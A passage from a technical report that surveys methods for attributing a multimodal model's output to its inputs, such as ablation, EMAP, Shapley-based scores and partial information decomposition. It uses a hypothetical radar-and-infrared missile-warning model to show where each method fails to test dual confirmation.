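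Gat and colleagues shuffled each case five times and averaged the results over the test set. They then divided the average by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer when comparing tasks, and by each model's own accuracy when comparing models.

LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures, was right 69.0 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 36.5 percent with shuffled pictures and 27.4 percent with shuffled questions. Dividing each loss by the original accuracy gives scores of 47 percent for the picture and 60 percent for the question.

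The method was good at exposing models that ignored an input. On a benchmark designed to stop models from guessing answers from the question's wording, the most accurate model that Gat and colleagues tested answered 83.1 percent of yes/no questions correctly with the right pictures and 82.5 percent with shuffled ones. In another benchmark, models judged whether a proposed answer to a question about a video was correct. The scores suggested that these models relied mostly on the answer's text, so Gat and colleagues trained a classifier on that text alone. It was right 68.7 percent of the time, compared with 67.4 percent for their best model that also used the video and the question. Correct answers tended to use positive words. If the infrared data in attack simulations gave away the answer in a similar way, shuffling the radar tracks could reveal that a warning model had learned to ignore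 radar.

Shuffling also showed a model relying more on sound when its images were poor. In a task of counting people from an image and a sound recording, the task-adjusted score for sound was 9.2 percent with good images and 23.9 percent with poor ones. The accuracies printed beside the second figure imply about 14 percent instead, which is still an increase.

Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, raised two objections to the method. First, the substitute can come from a case with the same answer or a different one. Replacing the radar track of an attack with one from another attack still supplies evidence of an attack, while a track from a quiet night removes it. If half the test cases are attacks, an alert that depends entirely on radar will survive about half the shuffles, so radar will score about 0.5 instead of 1. Hu and colleagues proposed separate scores for the two kinds of substitute.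 Second, the perceptual score measures what a modality adds when all the others are present, but does not isolate what the modalities achieve together.

Different ways of removing an input have led to conflicting conclusions. Gat and colleagues found that text mattered more than images in the models they tested. Parcalabescu and Frank cite an ablation study from the same year that found the opposite, though the two studies had only one model in common. Parcalabescu and Frank attribute the conflict to using accuracy as the measure, and propose one based on the model's output instead.

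During a live alert, a crew doesn't know the correct verdict, so it can't calculate the perceptual score as Gat and colleagues defined it. An analyst could instead replace the radar data with radar data from other occasions and count how often the system still issues the alert. Those occasions would have to be free of attacks, for the reason Hu and colleagues gave.

### Removing only the interaction between modalities

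Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, wanted to know whether models that combine images and text gain anything from considering the two jointly. Their method, empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP), keeps both modalities but removes the interaction between them. It replaces the model's score with the closest score that is a sum of one term for each modality. Applied to radar and infrared, the formula for a given case is:

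additive score = (average score of its radar data paired with every case's infrared data) + (average score of its infrared data paired with every case's radar data) − (average score over all possible pairs)

The analyst has to run the model on every possible pairing, so 1,000 cases require a million runs. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive score approximates the model's with a lower squared error over all these pairs. If accuracy does not fall when the additive scores replace the model's own, the model's accuracy on those cases did not depend on interaction.

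A small example shows what this can and cannot reveal. A model scores 4 if both sensors show an attack and −4 otherwise, with a threshold of 0. We apply EMAP to two cases, a quiet night and an attack that both sensors detect.

| Radar data from | Infrared data from | Model's score | Additive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | 4 | 2 |
| Attack | Quiet night | −4 | −2 |
| Quiet night | Attack | −4 | −2 |
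| Quiet night | Quiet night | −4 | −6 |

The scores change but all four verdicts stay the same. A model can therefore keep its accuracy under EMAP even though it never issues an alert unless both sensors support it. Hessel and Lee found that an additive score can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules for two yes-or-no inputs. The exceptions are "the inputs are the same" and "the inputs are different".

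Those exceptions matter for warning, because crews would have to compare a radar track with an infrared detection to check that both belong to the same missile. Hessel and Lee ran a similar test with synthetic data. They gave models two lists of numbers, and the right answer depended on whether the lists pointed in broadly the same direction. A neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0 percent to 53.8 percent after EMAP, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

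On real tasks, interaction often mattered less than expected. It did matter for questions about pictures, where benchmark designers had made both inputs necessary. Removing it with EMAP reduced LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3 to 40.5 percent on one benchmark and from 60.3 to 41.0 percent on another. Hessel and Lee also tried seven tasks based on social media posts, such as judging sentiment or popularity. In six of them, removing interaction from the best model barely changed its performance. On those tasks, the model and its additive version gave the same answer in more than 95 percent of cases on average, about as often as two copies of the model trained from different random starting points.

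EMAP does not show which modality mattered more, and it depends on mismatched pairs that may never occur in practice. Hessel and Lee say that comparing the original and additive scores for a single case can show that interaction changed the prediction, but they advise caution in drawing conclusions from individual cases.

A newer method, InterSHAP, needs only four runs per case for two modalities: one with both, one with each alone and one with neither. Its interaction term is half of:

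score with both − score with radar alone − score with infrared alone + score with neither

*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) applied this measure to models that predict brain tumour patients' survival from tissue images and gene activity. Interaction made up only 3 to 5 percent of the output in all four designs tested, including one that multiplies the two inputs together. The three most accurate designs had no more interaction than the least accurate one. *MSCR* (2026), which presents a method for training models to combine modalities, also uses the measure.

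Swift and colleagues read a negative interaction term as a sign of redundancy. The term would reveal redundancy in the model described earlier, which uses infrared when the plume is bright and radar only when it is not. Suppose this model scores 10 with both sensors, 10 with either alone and −6 with neither. Removing either sensor leaves the score at 10, but the interaction term is −8. Sensors can also be redundant when the term is zero. In case A of the toy model, either sensor alone was enough for an alert, but the interaction term is zero because the two contributions add up.

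### What a model does after losing a sensor

Bui and colleagues examine the errors a heart failure model makes when an input is missing. Its inputs are an echocardiogram, which is an ultrasound recording of the heart, and an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. The model estimates the percentage of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, and a patient at 40 percent or below counts as a case for referral. Hospitals can obtain an ECG almost anywhere, but an echocardiogram requires more equipment and expertise.

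Their method sorts the model's estimates into three groups:

- **Correct:** the estimate is on the right side of 40 percent and close to the true value.
- **Imprecise:** it is on the right side but too far from the true value.
- **Critical:** it is on the wrong side, so the model misses a patient or raises a false alarm.

Average error does not distinguish between the last two groups. Estimating 70 percent for a patient whose true value is 50 percent is a large error that doesn't affect the referral, but estimating 41 percent for a patient at 39 percent is a small error that leads to the wrong decision.

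Bui and colleagues attribute error to the inputs by measuring how much the average error grows when each one is missing. For each patient, they give a "win" to the input whose removal raises the error most. They also record the error for each input alone and each pair in a table they call a complementarity matrix. Two inputs are redundant if either alone does about as well as the pair, and complementary if the pair does much better than either.

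In the last part of the method, Bui and colleagues look at patients whom the model classifies correctly with all inputs but wrongly when one is missing. They call such a failure loud if the new estimate is close to 40 percent, where a cautious doctor would look again, and silent if it is far from 40 percent on the wrong side. Software that flags borderline estimates would catch only the loud failures.

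They tested the method on synthetic data in which they set how informative each input was. The echocardiogram was strongly informative except in about 18 percent of cases, where only the ECG was useful. Over 12 runs with different random seeds, removing the echocardiogram increased the average error by 5.5 percentage points, and removing the ECG increased it by 1.8. The echocardiogram was the more valuable input in every run and in 67 percent of individual cases. But the share of silent failures was almost the same for both inputs, at 31 percent without the echocardiogram and 32 percent without the ECG, and which was higher changed from run to run.

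A further synthetic test added simulated laboratory results as a third input, with 225 test cases.

| Inputs supplied | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Echocardiogram alone | 9.7 |
| ECG alone | 12.9 |
| Laboratory results alone | 13.4 |
| Echocardiogram with either of the others | about 8.3 |
| ECG and laboratory results | 11.3 |

Removing the echocardiogram from the full set of inputs added 3.8 points to the error, compared with 0.9 for the ECG and 0.7 for the laboratory results. The echocardiogram ranked first in 125 cases, the ECG in 56 and the laboratory results in 44. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are circular, since they recover a pattern the researchers had put into the data. The tests show that the software works, but not that any one input is better for real patients.

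The evidence from real patients is more limited, coming from a single run on 245 cases. The average error was 10.3 points with both inputs, 18.6 without the echocardiogram and 15.1 without the ECG. Bui and colleagues had not yet applied the error groups, the individual wins or the division into loud and silent failures to these patients. How much each input matters also depends on the measure. Losing the ECG raised the average error by more than half as much as losing the echocardiogram did, but it reduced the model's ability to rank patients below the 40 percent line ahead of those above it by only about a fifth as much.

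In missile warning, radar data is routinely missing for the first minutes after a distant launch. If a fusion model behaved like the one in the synthetic tests, about a third of the errors caused by the missing radar data would have scores far from the alert threshold, and a crew that rechecked only borderline scores would miss them. Bui and colleagues caution that distance from the threshold is only a rough substitute for a calibrated measure of confidence.

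### Attribution with only two sensors

Bui and colleagues describe attribution for individual cases as "partly degenerate" when there are only two inputs. Removing one input leaves just the other, so the input whose removal does the most harm is the one that performs better alone. With three inputs, the analyst can remove one and learn whether the other two make up for it.

For radar and infrared, any score for necessity, importance or share of credit is therefore calculated from the fused result and the two single-sensor results, sometimes with a run in which both sensors are missing. The two single-sensor results are what the crew needs to check dual confirmation, but naming only the higher-scoring sensor hides whether the other also supported the alert. If the threshold is 0 and radar alone scores 2.1 while infrared alone scores 2.0, only radar is named even though either sensor is enough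 for an alert.

Engineers could avoid the degeneracy by treating each satellite and each radar site as a separate input, but removing them one at a time could then hide the alert's dependence on one type of sensor. Suppose the score starts at −6, two satellites add 8 each and the radar adds nothing, for a total of 10. Removing either satellite leaves 2 and removing the radar leaves 10, so the alert survives every test. It appears not to depend on any one source, although all the evidence is infrared and a single large fire could have produced it. Removing both satellites lowers the score to −6 and cancels the alert, which shows that it depends on infrared. Statisticians call this leave-one-group-out, and for dual phenomenology each group has to contain every sensor that relies on the same physical effect.

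## Dividing credit between sensors with Shapley values

Removing radar from the full data and supplying radar alone can give very different measures of its contribution. With two sensors, radar's Shapley value is the average of the two. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 as a fair way to divide the joint winnings of players in a cooperative game. In machine learning, the players are usually a model's inputs and the winnings are its output.

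Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe the calculation of Shapley values as a random process. An analyst gives the inputs to the model one at a time in a random order and credits each with the change in score that follows. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

Two sensors can arrive in only two orders. Let v(R) be the score with radar alone, v(I) the score with infrared alone, v(RI) the score with both and v(none) the score with neither. Radar earns v(R) − v(none) if it arrives first and v(RI) − v(I) if it arrives second, so:

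Shapley value of radar = ½ [v(R) − v(none)] + ½ [v(RI) − v(I)]

Swapping R and I gives the value for infrared. With two sensors, an exact answer takes four runs of the model. Each extra sensor doubles the number of runs, so ten sensors would need 1,024. Much of the technical literature is about approximating Shapley values for models with hundreds of inputs, which is unnecessary with two.

The method owes much of its popularity to a theorem. The Shapley value is the only way of dividing credit that has four properties:

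- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to v(RI) − v(none), the total change in score.
- **Symmetry:** inputs that have the same effect in every combination get the same credit.
- **Dummy:** an input that never changes the score gets no credit.
- **Linearity:** if a model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, its credits are the sums of theirs.

These are sensible rules for dividing money. For checking dual confirmation, efficiency and symmetry cause a problem.

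### Equal shares in opposite cases

In case A of the toy model, either sensor's data alone would have produced the alert, while in case B neither would have. The table applies the formula to both cases, using the probability of an attack as the score.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither sensor | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Probability with one sensor | 0.881 | 0.269 |
| Probability with both sensors | 1.000 | 0.982 |
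| Added by a sensor that arrives first | 0.878 | 0.266 |
| Added by a sensor that arrives second | 0.119 | 0.713 |
| Shapley value of each sensor | 0.499 | 0.490 |

The rows for arriving first and second are very different in the two cases, but their averages are almost the same. A display of Shapley values would show an even split both times.

A little algebra explains why. Subtracting one sensor's formula from the other's, and then adding the two, gives:

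radar's value − infrared's value = v(R) − v(I)

radar's value + infrared's value = v(RI) − v(none)

If v(R) = v(I), the difference is zero and each sensor's value is half of v(RI) − v(none). This is true whatever score the sensors achieve alone, so an even split does not show whether either sensor was sufficient. A different way of averaging would not help, because any method that satisfies symmetry and efficiency gives the same result.

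Three models show how much the Shapley split can leave out. Each gives log-odds of −6 with no data and 10 with data from both sensors, and the alert threshold is 0. The first model treats the sensors as backups for each other, the second adds their evidence as in case A, and the third responds only when it has data from both.

| Model | Radar alone | Infrared alone | Both | Shapley value of each |
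|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor gives the full score | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Evidence adds up | 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Only both together count | −6 | −6 | 10 | 8 |

The first two models provide dual confirmation and the third does not.

### Reporting the interaction separately

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal proposed the Shapley–Taylor index, which gives the joint effect its own entry instead of dividing it between the inputs. For two sensors it has three parts:

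radar's own effect = v(R) − v(none)

infrared's own effect = v(I) − v(none)

interaction = v(RI) − v(R) − v(I) + v(none)

The three parts add up to v(RI) − v(none). A sensor's ordinary Shapley value is its own effect plus half the interaction.

| | Radar's own effect | Infrared's own effect | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.878 | 0.878 | −0.759 | 0.997 |
| Case B | 0.266 | 0.266 | +0.447 | 0.980 |

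The interaction is negative in case A because the sensors' effects overlap, and positive in case B because most of the rise in probability occurs only when both sensors' data are present.

Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that only their index has suitably extended versions of the four properties and a fifth, which stops a purely joint effect from being credited to individual inputs. The older Shapley interaction index keeps the ordinary Shapley values and lists the interaction beside them, so its parts do not add up to the total, a drawback that *Faith-Shap* (2022) also points out. The parts would add up to 0.238 in case A and 1.426 in case B.

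The Shapley–Taylor index does separate case A from case B, but only by rearranging the four scores that the analyst already had.

### Probabilities, log-odds and verdicts

The interaction terms in cases A and B are zero if the score is in log-odds. In case A the calculation is 10 − 2 − 2 − 6 = 0, and in case B it is 4 + 1 + 1 − 6 = 0. The interactions in the table above come from converting log-odds to probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. In case A, one sensor alone raises the probability to 88 percent, so the other can add at most 12 percentage points, however strong its evidence.

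Swift and colleagues avoided a similar artefact in their study of brain tumour patients by calculating Shapley values from the logarithm of a patient's risk, which their models predict directly. Converting the logarithm to the risk itself would have introduced multiplication, which would have looked like an interaction the models had learned.

In the toy model, each sensor's Shapley value on the log-odds scale is the amount it adds to the score, which is 8 in case A and 5 in case B. Adding that value to the starting score of −6 gives the score from one sensor alone, which is 2 in case A and −1 in case B. Unconverted Shapley values can therefore show whether one sensor alone is sufficient, but only if the model has no interaction. In the table of three models, the same sum gives 2 every time, while the true single-sensor scores are 10, 2 and −6. Converting the values to percentages loses the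 information even for an additive model, because both cases become 50–50.

The sign of the interaction on the probability scale also does not show whether either sensor is sufficient alone. With a threshold of 3, neither sensor in case A would be sufficient, but the interaction would still be −0.759.

An analyst can bring the threshold in by scoring the verdict itself, with 1 for an alert and 0 for no alert. If the model issues an alert with both sensors and none without data, the interaction has only three possible values:

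- −1 if either sensor would have been enough (case A)
- 0 if exactly one would have been enough (cases C and D)
- +1 if neither would have been enough (case B)

This is the only version of the calculation that exactly matches the dual-confirmation requirement, but it just restates the two single-sensor verdicts. The Shapley values on this scale are still ½ and ½ in both case A and case B.

Percentage shares can also hide a disagreement between sensors. In Case D, radar added 12 to the log-odds of an attack and infrared subtracted 2, so their Shapley values are 12 and −2. Many displays show positive shares that add up to 100 percent, which requires dropping the minus sign. Infrared then gets 2/14, or 14 percent, of the credit, and an officer could mistake its evidence against an attack for weak confirmation. On the probability scale, the same calculation gives infrared 0.9 percent for the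 same evidence, again without showing that it counted against an attack.

### Five methods built on the formula

Researchers who apply Shapley values to models with several modalities have to choose the players, the score and how to treat negative values. In 2022, Hu and colleagues introduced SHAPE, and Parcalabescu and Frank introduced MM-SHAP. *Enhancing Multimodal Cooperation via Sample-level Modality Valuation* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2023) applied the calculation to single cases. *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024) introduced InterSHAP. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) presented the most recent method covered here.

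| Method | Players | Score | Minus signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPE | Whole modalities | Accuracy on a test set | Kept |
| MM-SHAP | Pieces of text and patches of the image | Model's output for one case | Dropped |
| Sample-level valuation | Whole modalities | Number of modalities supplied if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0 | Kept |
| InterSHAP | Whole modalities | Probability of a class | Dropped |
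| MultiSHAP | Pieces of text and patches of the image, in pairs | Raw score for an answer, or similarity of image and text | Kept |

SHAPE and sample-level valuation require the correct verdict, so a crew could not calculate either during an alert. An auditor could still use them to check a model beforehand, but both reproduce the problem of the even split. Suppose a fusion model is right in 95 percent of test cases, half of which are attacks, so that always giving the same answer would be right half the time. SHAPE gives each sensor a score of 0.24 whether each alone is also right 95 percent of the time or does no better than guessing. To distinguish these situations, the auditor would also need SHAPE's separate cooperation score, which equals the interaction term and is −0.45 in the first situation and +0.45 in the second.

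Wei and colleagues designed their score to find the weaker modality in each training example, so that they could train the model on it more. If the attack is real, a correct verdict from one sensor is worth 1 and a correct verdict from both is worth 2. The Shapley values are 1 for each sensor in cases A and B, and 1.5 for radar and 0.5 for infrared in cases C and D. Infrared gets a quarter of the credit in case C, where it added nothing, and in case D, where it counted against the correct verdict. This happens because a correct verdict scores higher when more modalities are supplied, whether or not they help. Wei and colleagues assume that adding a modality does no harm, which they say is true in most applications. The assumption is reasonable for choosing what to train on, but it rules out the disagreement between sensors that a warning crew most needs to notice.

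MM-SHAP doesn't need a correct answer because it explains the model's output. It calculates a Shapley value for every piece of text and every patch of the image, then adds up the absolute values for each modality. Parcalabescu and Frank ignore the signs because they want to know whether the model used an input, not which way the input pushed the result. This was enough to compare models, and they found that some relied more on the image and others more on the text.

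Dropping signs before adding can also give credit to a sensor whose values cancel out. Suppose a radar track adds 8 to the log-odds, the brightness of an infrared signal adds 6 and its direction subtracts 6. Infrared as a whole has not changed the log-odds, but MM-SHAP would credit it with 12 out of 20, or 60 percent.

With two modalities, InterSHAP computes the same parts as the Shapley–Taylor index, then drops their signs and reports the interaction as a percentage of the whole. Interaction makes up 30 percent of the result in case A, where it represents overlap between two sufficient sensors, and 46 percent in case B, where it represents dependence on having both. Someone who saw only the percentages could not tell that the two situations are opposites.

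The percentage for a whole test set can be even lower. Wenderoth and colleagues average the interaction over all cases before dropping the sign, so positive and negative interactions cancel. They consider this a protection against inflated scores. In a test set with equal numbers of cases like A and B, interaction would come to 12 percent, less than in either kind of case.

Their data show how an average can hide rare cases. They trained a model to sort 7,132 blood-forming cells into four types from RNA and protein measurements. Interaction accounted for 1.9 percent of the model's behaviour overall, but predictions for the two rarest types, which made up 460 of the cells, depended largely on it. Almost all the cases a warning system handles are quiet, so an average over its working life would mostly describe how its model produces a "no attack" result.

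Researchers still use InterSHAP to judge new training methods. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that its method raised the interaction share from 5.78 to 7.32 percent on one dataset and from 1.34 to 2.54 percent on another. It treats these increases as evidence that the modalities complement each other better. However, InterSHAP ignores the sign of interactions, so greater overlap between the modalities could also have raised the share.

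Swift and colleagues print a formula that differs from the original definition. It compares half the interaction with the full Shapley values, which already include it. Applied to the toy model's probabilities, their formula gives 28 percent for case A and 19 percent for case B, reversing the order. Their software probably used the original definition, because it returned 99.7 percent on a purely joint task, for which the printed formula would give about 33 percent.

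MultiSHAP keeps the signs and works in much finer detail, estimating the interaction between each patch of an image and each piece of text. It calls positive interactions synergy and negative ones suppression, but neither indicates whether an answer is right. A model correctly answered no when asked whether both dogs in a picture were white, with more suppression than synergy. It answered wrongly when asked about the colour of a bottle top, with synergy making up 62 percent of the total interaction, much of it involving irrelevant objects nearby.

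Computing this detail is slow. Wang and Wang estimate each interaction from a random sample of input combinations, which took 70 seconds per case on a laptop with 128 samples and 17.5 seconds with 32. They say they score the model's predicted answer, but their formula uses the correct answer, which a crew would not have. The method also measures only interactions. In a model that adds up evidence in log-odds, like the toy model, every interaction between radar and infrared values would be zero, so cases A, B, C and D would all look the same.

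### Intervals around a Shapley value

All these methods return a single number for each quantity, with no indication of how far to trust it. Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, replace the number with a range. They use conformal inference, a family of statistical methods that sets the width of a range by checking predictions against cases with known answers. For radar and infrared, the procedure would be:

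1. Split a set of cases with known answers into two halves.
2. Use the first half to train a radar-only predictor, an infrared-only predictor and a predictor for both, and to choose a constant guess for when there are no data.
3. For each case in the second half, calculate the sensors' Shapley values, scoring each predictor by how much it reduces the error of the constant guess.
4. Estimate from these results how low and how high the Shapley values tend to be for cases resembling a new one.

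If the analyst accepts a 10 percent error rate, the range should contain the new case's Shapley value at least 90 percent of the time, less a correction for smoothing in the last step. This rate applies over many cases and does not certify the range for any particular alert. The guarantee also requires the new cases to come from the same population as the old ones, although Chandy and colleagues allow some kinds of case to become more or less common as long as the relation between the data and the right answer stays the same. A range calibrated on simulated attacks would lose its guarantee if real attacks produced different sensor readings.

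The range also does not describe how much a fused model relies on its sensors. The Shapley values come from separately trained predictors and depend on the right answer, which is the only unknown once the predictors have processed a new case. Suppose the predictors gave the probabilities of case A, and error was measured with logarithmic loss, as is common for probabilities. Radar's Shapley value would be either 3.0, if the attack was real, or −5.0, if it was not. In case B it would be 3.0 or −2.0. A wide range for radar would therefore mean that similar cases had included both attacks and false alarms, not that the model's use of radar was uncertain. And if the attack was real, radar's value would again be the same in cases A and B.

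Chandy and colleagues mainly use the ranges to choose which modalities to include. In a study of 557 people, they predicted memory and thinking scores from three kinds of brain measurement, and found that which measurements mattered varied with sex, genes and education. Their procedure gives priority to modalities whose ranges have the highest upper ends, so it favours a sensor that might be useful, whereas a crew looking for confirmation would care more about the lower end.

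Under a second theorem, the chosen modalities do nearly as well as the best possible choice. For classification, the theorem assumes that the modalities are almost independent. Radar and infrared data would not be independent in a calibration set with many attacks, because both sensors respond to the same missiles. Dual phenomenology requires the sensors to duplicate each other, which is when the guarantee is weakest.

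Warning crews may find the radar-only and infrared-only predictors from the second step most useful, since each could give a verdict from a single sensor. Chandy and colleagues leave for future work the case where data from different modalities arrive at different times, as infrared and radar data do after a distant launch.

### Estimating redundant, unique and synergistic parts

Partial information decomposition seems better suited to dual confirmation than an even split of credit, because it has a separate term for information that either source could supply. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) provided early estimates of the decomposition's terms for datasets and trained models. It used these estimates to choose a type of model for a new dataset, and the chosen models achieved more than 96 percent of the performance found by trying every type.

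Amit and colleagues published a faster method in November 2025 that needs no further training. Over many cases, their software collects the internal numbers a model computes for each modality and for its output. It sorts each set of numbers into a limited number of clusters and counts how often each cluster for one modality occurs with each cluster for the output. For a warning model, this would produce one table pairing radar with the output and another pairing infrared with the output.

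The software then considers every joint pattern of radar, infrared and output that would produce the same two tables. Radar's unique information is the least that radar could add to infrared in any of these patterns. The rest of radar's information about the output counts as redundant. Synergy is the information that radar and infrared actually provide together, minus the least they could provide together in any of the patterns.

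Amit and colleagues prove that their procedure converges to a single best solution from any starting point. The proof covers only the calculation after the clustering, so it does not guarantee that the clusters preserve the information the model used. Amit and colleagues also acknowledge that noise in the model's internal numbers can change the estimates. An analyst needs access to those numbers, which a supplier may not provide.

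A large share of unique information for radar does not show that radar was right, because unique information is about the model's output, which may be wrong. A share above zero does not prove that a modality supplied anything meaningful. When Amit and colleagues replaced the text with filler, the filler still received 52.3 percent of the credit. Their contribution score also gave each input about 50 percent whether the output was the sum or the product of the inputs.

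Redundant information, the part that sounds most like dual confirmation, can be high even when no alert has support from both sensors. Suppose radar detects something in half of all alerts and infrared in the other half, never both, and neither detects anything at other times. The table relating radar's detections to the output is then identical to the one for infrared. Those tables are also compatible with a pattern in which the two sensors always agree, so radar's unique information is zero and all its information about the output counts as redundant. The absence of joint detections affects only the synergistic part.

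## What to put in place of a missing sensor

Ablation and Shapley values both need a score for infrared without radar, and that score depends on the stand-in that replaces the radar data. In a model that simply adds up evidence, both methods give:

radar's measured contribution = what the radar data add to the score − what the stand-in adds

The measurement is therefore correct only if the stand-in adds nothing to the score.

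### Three meanings of an empty radar channel

An empty channel seems the natural stand-in for radar, but a radar channel can be empty for three different reasons:

- The radar was working and a missile would have been in its view, but it detected nothing.
- The radar was down.
- The object had not yet come into the radar's view.

The first is evidence against an attack, which engineers who write tracking software call negative information. *The Role of Bounded Fields-of-View and Negative Information in Finite Set Statistics* (LeGrand and Ferrari, 2020) gives the rule for using it. For each place where an object might be, the software multiplies the probability that the object is there by the chance that the sensor would have missed it. Outside the sensor's view that chance is 1, so the multiplication leaves that probability unchanged.

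The same reasoning gives a value for an empty channel in an attack assessment. *Fusion of labeled RFS densities with minimum information loss* (2019) simulates sensors that detect 98 percent of the targets in view and none outside it. A radar with that detection rate would miss an attack in its view 2 percent of the time, and would almost always detect nothing when there was no attack. An empty channel therefore adds the natural logarithm of 0.02, or −3.9, to the log-odds of an attack. At a detection rate of 70 percent, the paper's lower setting, it adds only −1.2. If the radar is down or the missile is still below the horizon, the channel is as likely to be empty with an attack as without one, so it adds 0.

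We can therefore give "saw nothing" a value of −4 in the toy model. In case A, the score starts at −6, each sensor adds 8, and the alert threshold is 0.

| Stand-in for radar | It adds | Score without radar | Verdict | Radar's measured contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar was down, or object not yet in view | 0 | 2 | Alert | 8 |
| Radar saw nothing | −4 | −2 | No alert | 12 |

Replacing radar's reading with "saw nothing" overstates radar's contribution by half. It also makes infrared look insufficient, when infrared alone would have produced the alert. If the analyst replaces infrared's reading with −4 in the same way, radar looks insufficient too, and a crew would wrongly conclude that it had no dual confirmation.

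The opposite mistake, recording a working radar as down, is more dangerous. Suppose a large fire adds 8 to the score through infrared, while the radar covers the right part of the sky and detects nothing. The score should be −2, but the software would return 2 and issue a false alert.

A model can learn these differences only if its input encodes them. Suppose all three situations reach the model as the same row of zeros, and the missile is in radar view in half of the attack examples. The channel is then empty in 51 percent of attack examples and in nearly all quiet ones, so a well-trained model would learn to add −0.7 whenever the channel is empty. That is too low before the missile comes into view, when the right value is 0, and much too high if the channel is still empty afterwards, when the right value is −3.9.

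Tracking researchers have found that fusion can perform worse than a single sensor when it treats areas a sensor cannot see as areas where it found nothing. *Distributed Multi-sensor Multi-view Fusion based on Generalized Covariance Intersection* (2019) describes two sensors with different fields of view and two targets, each visible to only one sensor. The fusion rule multiplied the sensors' estimates, and a sensor's estimate was close to zero wherever it had detected nothing, even outside its view. The fused system could lose a target that one sensor had clearly detected.

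A single "sensor missing" flag cannot describe a partial failure. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) trains a driving model with simulated faults, such as the loss of distant laser returns or a blocked wedge of the view. A mask records how badly each fault has damaged each part of the input, from 0 for untouched to 1 for destroyed. The equivalent for a warning radar would be a record of which parts of the sky it covered at each moment.

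Attribution may not reveal that a model treats missing input as evidence. *What is Missing?* (2026) examines image networks thought to rely on the absence of something, including one in which the lack of a coloured patch indicated a malignant sample. Ordinary attribution maps showed little or no sign that the patch's absence had influenced the result. A map of an empty radar channel could also look blank even if the missing data had lowered the score.

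### Five kinds of stand-in

*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) divides replacements for a missing input into fixed values (such as zeros), values drawn at random from a background set, and values drawn to fit the remaining inputs. Averages and learned placeholders are also common.

| Stand-in | What the model receives as radar data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
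| Zeros | Zero for every value | The model may read it as "saw nothing" or as an impossible object |
| Average | The mean of each value over past cases | It blends attacks with quiet nights into data no radar would produce |
| Another case's data | Real radar data from a different occasion | The track does not match the infrared detection |
| Conditioned draw | Radar data from cases with similar infrared data | It brings back information about the missing radar |
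| Learned placeholder | A code that the model has learned to treat as "missing" | It works only if training included cases without radar |

Replacing a missing sensor's reading with its average over past cases can make the other sensor look too strong or too weak. Suppose half the past cases are attacks in which radar adds 8, and half are quiet nights on which it adds −4. If the model's response to radar is linear, the average reading adds 2. In case B, where each sensor adds 5 and neither is sufficient alone, infrared with this stand-in scores −6 + 5 + 2 = 1, which is enough for an alert, so infrared wrongly appears sufficient. If the past cases come from a real archive, nearly all of them are quiet and the average is close to −4, which makes infrared look weaker than it is.

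Drawing the missing radar data from other cases avoids blended readings, but it can pair an infrared plume in one country with the track of a missile launched from another. Conditioning avoids such mismatches by choosing radar data that fit the infrared. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* reports the objection that conditioning defeats the purpose of removing an input, because removal should break that input's link with the remaining ones.

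In the toy model, the objection holds if the analyst averages scores but not if the analyst averages probabilities. Infrared alone gives an 88 percent probability of attack in case A. If radar detects 98 percent of attacks, about 86 percent of the matching radar draws will be attack tracks and the rest will show nothing. The scores average 8.4, so radar appears to contribute only 1.6 instead of 8. But the probabilities average 88 percent, the same as infrared alone gives. Conditioning can therefore test whether infrared is sufficient, as long as the analyst averages probabilities and draws from cases with a realistic share of attacks. For nuclear attack, someone would have to estimate that share by judgement.

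*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) takes another approach and generates counterfactual versions of the case to use as stand-ins.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

Even a replacement input that carries no evidence can mislead if nothing like it appeared in training, because training then does not determine how the model responds to it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that explanations based on such inputs partly reflect accidents such as the model's random initial weights. If the score falls when an analyst replaces the radar input, the cause may be the lost radar evidence or the unfamiliar replacement.

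Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) give an example from driving in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* They tested models that find objects by combining cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They scored the models by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Model | Both sensors | Cameras only | Lidar only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fusion model | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
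| The same model, trained with sensors sometimes missing | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| New design with a separate camera pathway | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| Separate camera-only model | – | 32.6 | – |

A model built for cameras alone scored 32.6. The standard model had never learned to work without lidar, so an analyst who removed lidar from it would wrongly conclude that the cameras could detect nothing by themselves. Hiding sensors at random during training helped a little but made the model worse with both sensors. The new design matched the camera-only model when Zhang and colleagues sometimes hid lidar during its training with both sensors. When they never hid lidar during that training, it scored 5.2 on cameras alone.

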